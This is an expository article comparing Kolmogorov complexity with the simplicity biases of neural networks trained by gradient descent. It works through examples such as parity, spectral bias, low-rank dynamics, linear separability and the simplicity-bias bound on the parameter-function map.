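# Kolmogorov Complexity and the Simplicity Biases of Gradient Descent

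## What are the two kinds of simplicity, and how can they come apart?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s, and it is the central quantity of algorithmic information theory. Gradient descent is the procedure used to train almost all neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. It adjusts a network's numerical settings in many small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

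A function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every input, can be simple because a short program computes it or because a network learns it early and easily under gradient descent. The simplicity bias of neural networks is the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on functions that are simple by some stated measure, and program length is one of the measures researchers have proposed. The two kinds of simplicity agree on many functions but disagree badly on others.

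### Kolmogorov complexity

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats the block 0001, and a single line of code can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third has about four zeros for every one but no other pattern, and a good code uses this imbalance to compress it to roughly 7,200 bits. Any regularity, exact or statistical, makes a shorter description possible.

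Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The complexity of x is K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), counts the bits in the smallest program that turns y into x, so it measures what remains to be described once y is known. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every input x. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) similarly defines K(P), for a probability distribution P, as the length of the shortest program that takes an outcome and computes its probability.

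The shortest program for a string depends on the computer, but switching computers changes its length by at most a fixed amount. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) explains why using the example of a self-extracting archive, a compressed file bundled with its own decompressor. Suppose the shortest description of a string x on some machine V is y. If v is a program that makes U imitate V, then U can produce x by running v with y appended, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|. The length of v depends on the two machines, not on x.

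An overhead of a few thousand bits is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but for small objects it can outweigh everything else. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has a table of only 128 outputs, and the imitating program v may well be longer than that, so a suitable choice of machine can make almost any such table look simple. This is one of Grünwald's two reasons why K is not directly useful for small samples of data.

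His other reason is that no program computes K. Running every program up to the length of x and picking the shortest that prints x fails because some programs never halt, and no general method can tell which, as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) notes. No other method works either. If a program for K existed, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above m. That program would need only about log₂ m bits to store m, plus a constant, so for large m it would be shorter than m bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string with complexity above m.

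Upper bounds are easier to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how a computer can keep tightening the bound by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This record eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. Lower bounds for individual strings are mostly impossible to prove. Shen gives the example of a string produced by a million coin tosses. Its complexity is almost certainly above 100,000 bits, but he roughly estimates that the usual formal theories of arithmetic and sets cannot prove this for any particular string.

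Counting still shows that nearly all members of a large family lack short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁷ programs shorter than n − 7 bits, so fewer than one string in a hundred has a program more than 7 bits shorter than the string itself.

### Minimum description length

Statisticians who want to use these ideas on real data need a quantity they can compute. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978, replaces the universal computer with a code restricted enough that one can always find the shortest description it allows. The restricted code will miss some regularities.

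The earliest version uses a two-part code. One part describes a hypothesis H about the data D, and the other describes D with the help of H. The principle selects the H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L is the length of a description in bits. Grünwald illustrates this with points on a graph. A straight line has few coefficients to describe but leaves large errors, which also take bits to describe. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but it has many coefficients to describe and typically predicts new points badly. The total is usually smallest for a curve of moderate degree that fits the points well but not perfectly.

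If H assigns probabilities, the natural length for the second part is L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), which is shorter for data that are more probable under H. The length of the first part is harder to define, because the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. This problem is acute for neural networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a code for a network's weights has to round them to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts. Allowing hypotheses that express any computable rule avoids some of this arbitrariness. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls a two-part code universal if its best total length never exceeds that of any other two-part code by more than a constant, and proves that such codes exist. Like the guarantee for K, this one holds only up to a constant, so it is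 weak on small data sets.

### What gradient descent does

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The common ReLU unit, for example, replaces negative sums with zero. The weights, written together as θ, determine which function the network computes. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, F(θ), which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. The gradient ∇F(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction: θ_new = θ_old − η∇F(θ_old), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, so each step takes much less computation. This rule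 does not include program length, so any preference training has for short programs must arise indirectly.

Whether a network "can learn" a function involves three separate questions. A function is *representable* if some setting of the weights computes it. It is *reachable* if training, from the usual random start and in a reasonable number of steps, arrives at such a setting. Many functions agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere, and the *preferred* one is the one training tends to end on. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes training end on one function that fits the examples rather than another.

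*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where a network can represent bad solutions that SGD does not find. The network has one hidden layer, and the data can be divided into two classes by a flat boundary with a gap on either side. If the network is large enough, some weight settings fit every training example but still fail on new ones. SGD provably reaches a perfect fit while avoiding these settings, and the paper's bound on its error on new data does not grow with the number of units.

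### Parity and the random linear classifier

The parity function on 1,000-bit strings computes whether the number of ones is odd or even. A program for it loops over the bits and flips its output each time it reads a 1. The only number it has to store is the length, 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, so K is about 10 bits plus a constant for the loop.

A small network can represent the function. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) construct one with a single hidden layer of 1,001 ReLU units, one more than the number of bits. They also prove that when gradient descent with a little random noise starts from Gaussian (bell-curve) weights, the number of steps it needs to make any meaningful progress grows exponentially with the number of bits. This is because the gradient carries almost no signal at nearly all of the weight settings that training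 visits.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same parity over all the bits becomes learnable in a modest number of steps if each first-layer weight starts at exactly +1 or −1, chosen at random. This exception is narrow. In the paper's experiments with 50 bits, accuracy fell as more Gaussian noise was added to these starting weights, and choosing them at random from −2, −1, 1 and 2 did not work either. The claim that standard training fails on parity should therefore specify the usual continuous starting weights.

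A linear classifier with random signs gives each of the 1,000 input positions a weight of +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, and outputs the sign of the weighted sum. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such classifiers, all different. By the counting argument, almost every one has a K of about 1,000 bits, which means its shortest program is about as long as a list of its signs.

Gradient descent has little trouble learning a linear rule whose weights are random signs. A single unit suffices, and logistic regression, the standard way to train one, has a loss surface with only one valley. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analysed such classifiers on random inputs and checked its formulas in simulations with 1,000 weights. With a well-chosen penalty on large weights, logistic regression came extremely close to the lowest error any method could achieve, and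 its error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The paper drew the rule's weights from a Gaussian distribution, but logistic regression does equally well when they are random signs, because the inputs favour no direction and the penalty depends only on the overall size of the weights.

Description length predicts the opposite order of difficulty. In Python, parity takes 17 characters, or 136 bits. Recording a yes-or-no label without a rule takes one bit, so for an ideal two-part coder, the parity program gives a shorter total description after about 140 examples. Learning the 1,000 random signs takes at least 1,000 examples, since each label carries at most one bit of information about them. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) puts the threshold for perfect prediction at about 1.25 examples per weight, or about 1,250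 here. Ordinary logistic regression, which does not use the fact that the weights are signs, improves more gradually but still learns the function. A network with the usual starting weights stays at chance on parity, even though parity should have needed several times fewer examples.

Two functions can also have about the same K but lie at opposite ends of what gradient descent can learn. The parity of a random subset of the 1,000 positions has about the same K as the random classifier, because naming the subset takes one bit per position. In an experiment in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017), a network large enough to represent every such parity made no progress beyond guessing once the inputs had around 30 bits. Yet the examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Shoshani and Shamir point out that Gaussian elimination,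 the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, recovers it from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits.

Part of the explanation is that K ignores how much computation is needed. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticize classical information theory in general for this, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has low K. Yet if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the string from coin tosses, and a learner with limited computing power will find nothing in it to learn.

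### Causal mechanisms

The gap between the two kinds of simplicity matters most when people hope a network will learn how its data was generated. A causal mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes, written P(effect | causes). A causal factorization is the joint distribution of all the variables, written as the product of their mechanisms.

Janzing and Schölkopf give an example with two variables. The cause X is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The effect Y is a measurement with Gaussian noise of width σ around μ + λX, so changing X from −1 to +1 moves the bell curve by 2λ. The causal factorization is P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), where P(x) is a fair coin and P(y|x) is a bell curve whose centre depends on x. The joint distribution also equals P(y)P(x|y), but here P(y) is a mixture of two bell curves, with two humps if they lie far enough apart, and P(x|y) is an S-shaped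 curve whose position and steepness depend on the same μ, λ and σ. Describing these two factors separately means specifying those numbers twice, and it leaves the two humps unexplained. Janzing and Schölkopf argue that causal factorizations generally tend to be simpler, as measured by K, on the postulate that the mechanisms in nature are set independently of one another.

If they are right, a learner that minimized description length would tend to favour causal mechanisms, given enough data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models neural networks as learners of this kind. In its example, a network sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. The background takes few bits to describe and usually predicts the right label. The bird's own features take more bits to describe, but they predict better and still work when a water bird stands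 on land. On this account, a network should rely on the background when it has few examples, and switch to the bird's features once it has enough that the better predictions save more bits than the longer description adds.

Parity shows that such an account cannot hold for every function, since training may never reach the shorter description. If causal mechanisms are short programs, does gradient descent find them? Gradient descent has no difficulty with the switch and its bell curve, because the mechanism there is a straight line plus noise. A mechanism that worked like parity would be just as short, but a network with the usual starting weights would very likely miss it.

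## Which functions do gradient-trained networks learn first and fit most easily?

Researchers have proposed several measures of simplicity other than program length, most of them based on patterns in how networks train. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes these measures as inequivalent, so a function can be simple by one and complex by another. Each also disagrees with program length in both directions, since some functions with short programs count as complex and some with long programs count as simple.

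### Low frequency

Almost any function on an interval or a circle is a sum of sine and cosine waves, and the frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes. Networks tend to learn the low-frequency waves first, which Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one. Small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high frequencies most, which suggests that fitting them requires more finely tuned weights.

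A simplified network explains the order. If a network is wide enough and suitably scaled, its weights move so little during training that its outputs change almost linearly with them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives what happens under squared loss. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples (output minus target), and let J be the matrix that records how fast each output changes with each weight. The gradient of the loss ½|r|² is Jᵀr, so a step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. The outputs change by J times that amount, which gives

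r_new = r − ηHr, where H = JJᵀ.

The matrix H, called the neural tangent kernel, has eigenvectors: patterns of error that it only rescales, each by its own factor λ_k, the eigenvalue. When the examples cover the input space densely, these patterns become functions, or eigenfunctions. Each step multiplies the error c_k along pattern k by 1 − ηλ_k, so after t steps

c_k(t) = (1 − ηλ_k)ᵗ c_k(0) ≈ exp(−ηλ_k t) c_k(0),

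where the approximation holds if ηλ_k is small. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 4.6/(ηλ_k) steps. With ηλ_k = 0.01 that is about 460 steps. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller needs about 46,000, and after the first 460 its error has fallen by less than 5%. Larger steps offer little relief, because the error along the largest eigenvalue grows once η exceeds 2/λ_max.

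Frequency affects learning speed only through the eigenvalues. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with data spread evenly around a circle. The eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalue for frequency k shrinks like 1/k², so the learning time grows like k². In their experiments, the learning time grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, even in networks with five and ten hidden layers, which the theory does not strictly cover.

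By this law, sin(1000x) takes a million times as many steps to learn as sin(x), although its program is only a few characters longer. Conversely, a sum of the ten lowest frequencies, each with a random 100-digit amplitude, varies slowly, but its program has to store about 3,300 bits.

The low-frequency preference depends on details of the network. Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot represent cos(3θ), though it can represent the higher-frequency cos(4θ). In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) deliberately changed the eigenvalues by multiplying each ReLU unit by a window that confines it to a small part of the input range. This reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning from 190,000 to 4.5 in a model of the same size.

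The loss also affects which frequencies a network learns first. Networks that solve differential equations often train on a loss that contains derivatives of their output, and differentiating sin(kx) multiplies its amplitude by k. *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* (2026) shows that this amplification can outweigh the network's bias toward low frequencies, so that it learns high frequencies first. Dolean found the same reversal in the windowed network. Gradient descent alone therefore does not produce spectral bias, which depends on the combination of network, loss and data set.

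### Low degree and low sensitivity

Functions of yes-or-no inputs can be broken into products instead of waves. If each input is +1 or −1, every function is a weighted sum of products over subsets of the inputs, and each product is a parity function. The function's degree is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero weight. For example, the majority vote of three inputs equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), so its degree is 3.

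A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. A function's largest sensitivity and its degree are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a constant times a fixed power of the other.

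The eigenvalue argument carries over to this setting. In a wide network with Gaussian starting weights, the entry of H for two inputs depends only on how many bits they share. By symmetry, the eigenfunctions are therefore the parities, and all parities of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to a fixed total. With 30 inputs, there are 30 parities of degree 1, so each can have up to 1/30 of the total, but there are 142,506 parities of degree 5, so each can have at most 1/142,506. This limit makes higher-degree parities slow to learn, at least up to a degree of half the number of inputs.

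A function that reads 10 of 1,000 bits and looks up the answer in a random table has a degree of at most 10 and an average sensitivity of about 5, but its shortest program needs about 1,024 bits for the table. Parity over all 1,000 bits has a degree and a sensitivity of 1,000, even though a short program can compute it.

Recent theory has strengthened the case for a low-sensitivity bias, but its predictions don't always hold in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some input at which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. The function FIRST, which returns the first bit, has no such input, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to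 learn FIRST, yet in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical input lengths. Evidently, a guarantee about random weights and very long inputs can be a poor guide to training on inputs of ordinary length.

The bias toward simple functions can also hurt learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes other work from 2026 that built data sets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy examples because their bias is so extreme.

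### Low rank

A linear network has no nonlinear units, so it multiplies its input by a series of matrices, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Any matrix splits into separate channels, each of which maps one input pattern to one output pattern. The strength of a channel is its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of channels with nonzero strength.

Suppose a two-layer network has to learn a channel of strength σ, from inputs that vary equally in all directions. If the layers have strengths a and b in that channel, the network's strength is s = ab and the loss is ½(σ − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps makes a grow at the rate b(σ − s) and b at the rate a(σ − s). If the two start equal, then

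ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

While s is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2σ. If two channels with σ = 10 and σ = 1 both start from s = 0.000001, the strong one reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 0.8, when the weak one has only reached 0.000005. The weak channel gets halfway at t ≈ 6.9, and for most of the time in between the network computes a matrix of almost exactly rank one. This bias toward strong channels comes from multiplying layers that start small. A single layer doesn't have it, because there ds/dt = σ − s and all channels close the same fraction of their gap in the same time.

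*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended a standard result for linear networks to convolutional and attention-based networks. In its framework, training moves between saddles, points where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction. In the conference version, a function is "simple" if a few hidden units can express it. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studied the first escape from a saddle in deep ReLU networks with small starting weights. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times the next one, so it is at least twice as large in layer 16.

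A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix formed by multiplying a column of random signs by a row of random signs has rank one, but its shortest program is about 2,000 bits long. The identity matrix of the same size, which copies its input, has rank 1,000 but a very short program.

Changing the optimizer can remove the low-rank order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Muon, an optimizer used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update's nonzero singular values are about equal. In a simplified version of Muon, all channels grow at the same speed, and the weakest finish first.

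In one experiment, a linear network had to map four numbers to four vectors, with seven input formats and seven output formats. It saw only 14 of the 49 format pairings in training. SGD found a solution of rank about four that captured the rule shared across formats and worked on the unseen pairings. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on many of the others.

### Linear separability

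Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary divides them. In 2020 Shah and colleagues tested how strongly networks prefer such boundaries, using data in which either of two coordinates predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the classes along the first, linear coordinate. Along the second, the slab coordinate, one class filled a middle slab and the other filled the slabs on either side. The networks relied on the linear coordinate. Their accuracy fell to chance when it was scrambled and did not change when the slab coordinate was scrambled. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the preference persisted even when the gap between the classes was narrower along the linear coordinate than along the slab coordinate.

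The two rules, x > 0 and |x| > 1, differ in length by a couple of characters. Description length would predict at most a mild preference between them, but the networks' preference was nearly total. Conversely, the random-sign classifier from the previous section is linear but long to describe.

An image version of the test gives the same result on a more recent type of network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, joined each handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to determine the label. A small vision transformer classified 99.85% of test images correctly. Its accuracy was still 99.85% with the photographs scrambled, but fell to 48.05%, about chance, with the digits scrambled.

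A strong signal can outweigh SGD's preference for linear features, however. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label. The pixel offers about the simplest linear rule possible. They found that SGD still relied mainly on the digit's shape when the pixel was faint enough, and favoured the pixel only at higher intensities. They explain this by analogy with singular values, arguing that SGD learns the stronger feature first, whether or not it is the simpler one.

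### Learning in order of complexity

Other work follows a single network through training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* describes a 2019 finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a linear classifier could account for most of a network's early gains in performance, and that more complex functions came later. Subsequent work cited in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* found a similar order in how networks learn to use the statistics of the data. An image classifier first uses differences between the average images of the classes, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and finally statistics that involve three or more pixels.

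Because of this learning order, stopping training early can give a better classifier when some labels are wrong. Basri and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after randomly changing half the labels. Its accuracy on clean test images first rose sharply, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels.

A network can easily tell apart two classes of noisy images at this first stage if their averages differ by a random pattern of 1,000 light and dark pixels, even though the pattern takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If the class is instead the product of three coin tosses, each written as +1 or −1, a short program can compute it by multiplying the tosses. But both classes have the same averages and pairwise correlations, so a network can't tell them apart until it uses all three tosses together.

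### Where the measures disagree

The majority vote of 1,001 bits has a flat boundary. Its average sensitivity is only about 25, because flipping one bit changes the result only when the vote is nearly tied. But its degree is 1,001, as high as parity's. Degree is misleading here because it counts the inputs in the largest product in the sum, however small that product's weight. For majority, about 64% of the total squared weight is on single inputs, which a network can learn early.

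The identity matrix is simple by the measure of linearity but complex by the measure of rank, because it is a linear function of full rank. A step from 0 to 1 is linearly separable, since one threshold describes it, but its sharp edge contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Even frequency alone can be ambiguous. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie along a more intricately curved path through the input space, because a function can oscillate quickly along the path while varying slowly in the space around it.

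### Activation functions that weaken the bias

A network's activation function, the nonlinear function applied by each unit, strongly affects which functions the network learns easily. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activations suited to particular tasks. They represented each activation as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to reduce error on held-out data. They measured complexity by total variation, which sums the rises and falls in the network's output along straight lines between training examples.

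On image classification, the search gained almost nothing over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant much like the widely used GeLU. But learned activations gave clear improvements when the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, such as electricity records, learned activations closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. On addition modulo 27, they made training about ten times faster. Across 22 arithmetic-like tasks, one shared activation reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.

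Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. That fits their evidence on total variation, but Dragutinović and colleagues changed what the same network learned by changing the optimizer, so the architecture and the optimizer both matter. Training time matters too. In a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph test, a learned activation could steer a network towards the photographs, but with enough further training the network came to rely mainly on the digits.

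Findings about ReLU also appear to conflict. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) argues that ReLU weakens spectral bias compared with smooth activations such as tanh, because each ReLU unit can put a kink in the output. In the tabular experiments of Teney and colleagues, ReLU gave the smoothest functions and tanh gave sharper ones. However, their tanh had an adjustable factor on its input, and a large factor makes its S-curve almost a step. Claims that one activation favours simpler functions than another therefore need to state the scale of the inputs.

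Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a separate curve for each connection. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), they learn high frequencies more evenly than standard networks, but this can make training less stable.

### Effective degree

Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed a measure that applies to many kinds of network. They draw straight lines between pairs of data points, record the network's output along each line, and fit it with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in which T_k has degree k. If c_k is the coefficient of T_k, the effective degree is the sum of k|c_k|, averaged over many lines. A curve with coefficient 1 on T₁ and 0.01 on T₁₀ has an ordinary degree of 10 but an effective degree of 1.1, so the measure avoids the problem that ordinary degree has with the majority function.

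Across 27 ways of training an image classifier, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy more closely than the size of the weights or the sharpness of the loss surface did. Adding effective degree as a penalty during training raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 87.8% to 90.8%. Rewarding simplicity does not push a network to replace a simple feature with a more complex one, and the penalty did not help the network that relied on digits and did not use the photographs. That network still scored 47.95% with the digits scrambled.

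Effective degree also provides evidence that networks do not always learn simpler functions first. A transformer trained on division modulo 97 memorized its training examples long before it could answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the transformer's effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around the time its error on new examples dropped, and then fell. Training reached the general rule after the memorized answers, even though the rule was simpler.

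Effective degree is no closer to program length than the older measures are. A linear function with 1,000 random weights has degree 1 along every line, no matter how many bits the weights take. The polynomial T₁₀₀₀ has an effective degree of 1,000 on the line from −1 to 1, but a short loop can compute it from T₀ = 1, T₁ = x and the rule T_{k+1} = 2xT_k − T_{k−1}. Doubling a function's output doubles its effective degree but adds only a few characters to its program.

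## Are networks biased towards functions with short programs?

One way to test for a bias towards short programs is to look at networks before training, since a network with random weights already computes some function. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them, and the prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. In many common networks, P(f) falls steeply as f becomes more complex, and several papers describe this as a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity.

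### The simplicity-bias bound

The theoretical argument adapts Levin's coding theorem, a standard result of algorithmic information theory. Suppose the weights have finite precision, so that there are finitely many settings. A short program can run through all of them, record which function each one computes, and so tabulate P(f). From this table it can build a code that gives common functions short codewords, of about −log₂ P(f) bits each. A function that appears once in 1,024 draws gets a codeword of about 10 bits. The map and the codeword together specify f, so

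K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(map) + constant.

If the map has a short description, a function with a high probability must have a short program. The program that decodes the function would take extremely long to run, but K doesn't depend on running time.

Because K is uncomputable, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a practical version that Dingle and colleagues had derived for input-output maps in general:

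P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b).

K̃ is a computable proxy for K, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The map must have a short description and must send many weight settings to the same function. It should also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, because K̃ is high for these even though short programs can generate them.

The bound would hold even if all functions were equally likely, so it does not show that any bias exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, and add that the result is rigorous only for the true K, and only when K is large. Experiments are needed to test whether networks are biased and whether K̃ tracks the bias.

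### Boolean functions of seven inputs

A function of seven yes-or-no inputs is a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Some functions appeared again and again, though even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws, and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude.

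For K̃ they used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct "words" found while reading the 128-bit table. They averaged the counts from reading it forwards and backwards, then multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. They defined the complexity of a constant table as 7. Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The same pattern appeared when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean formula, or by how often flipping one or two inputs changes the output. The experiment therefore supports a bias towards simplicity, but not specifically towards short programs.

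The prior matters for learning only if training favors the same functions as the prior. To test this, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on 118 of the 128 table entries and counted how often training produced each function. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often random weights that fit the data would produce each function. The frequencies and estimates agreed closely, with some scatter, but much less closely when they assumed a smaller spread of weights in the estimates. They used Adam and another variant of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task.

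If the agreement holds, the bias does not require gradients. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when the target is simple, it may take only a few random draws of the weights to find one that fits the training data.

### Changing the strength of the bias

ReLU networks have a strong simplicity bias that barely changes with the scale of the weights, so it is hard to show that the bias is what helps them predict new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by using tanh networks, whose bias varies with σ, the standard deviation of the starting weights. When σ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When σ is large, it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow and the simplicity bias is weaker. The journal version appeared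 in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

Weakening the bias modestly can make a random network much more likely to compute a complex function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of functions with complexity K grows like 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 150 are collectively about a million times as likely as those of complexity 50.

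Mingard and colleagues found nearly the first situation in ten-layer networks with σ = 1. With σ = 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that they made up most of the draws. After training on 64 of the 128 table entries, the σ = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks learned more complex ones. When the target was simple, the σ = 1 networks predicted the other 64 entries much better than the σ = 8 networks did. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

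Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, this is about 0.1%. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. The result matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

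They found a similar pattern on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs, where a larger σ worsened predictions and tilted the prior towards complex functions. For images, they could not compute the full prediction, and they measured complexity by how densely decision boundaries fill the space of inputs. This measure is closer to sensitivity than to program length.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the setting of the seven-input experiments "extremely unrealistic" and never accepted the paper. The researchers replied that the network can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions, can easily overfit, and behaves much like an infinitely wide network. This answers the complaint about the network's small size well, but a 128-bit table is still so short that its K depends heavily on the choice of computer. The results are therefore about Lempel-Ziv complexity and apply to K only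 by analogy.

### Language models

Goldblum and colleagues extended the claim to language models in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They generated sequences of length 100 with OpenAI's GPT-2, both after its usual training and with random weights. In both cases the sequences were simpler on average than uniformly random ones, with an extremely low p-value. Randomly initialized models could also complete short bit strings better than chance if the strings were simple.

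The result shows that the preference exists before any training on text. But uniformly random sequences are a weak baseline, since a model that merely tends to repeat itself would pass the test. Goldblum and colleagues correctly treat repetition as one instance of low Kolmogorov complexity, but a bias towards repetition is much narrower than a bias towards short programs.

### Simple functions that almost never appear

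The bound limits P(f) only from above. A function with a high probability must be simple, but a simple function can have any probability up to the bound, including zero. For example, a network that could compute only constant functions would satisfy the bound, even though every other simple function would have probability zero.

Many functions have probabilities far below the ceiling. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes having many outputs with low complexity and low probability as a signature of simplicity bias in input-output maps. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) partly explains this, based on tests of maps including a single-unit network with seven inputs and coarsely rounded weights. Outputs further below the ceiling came from simpler inputs to the map, which for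 the network are its weight settings. Few weight settings are simple, so a function that only simple settings can produce has a low probability.

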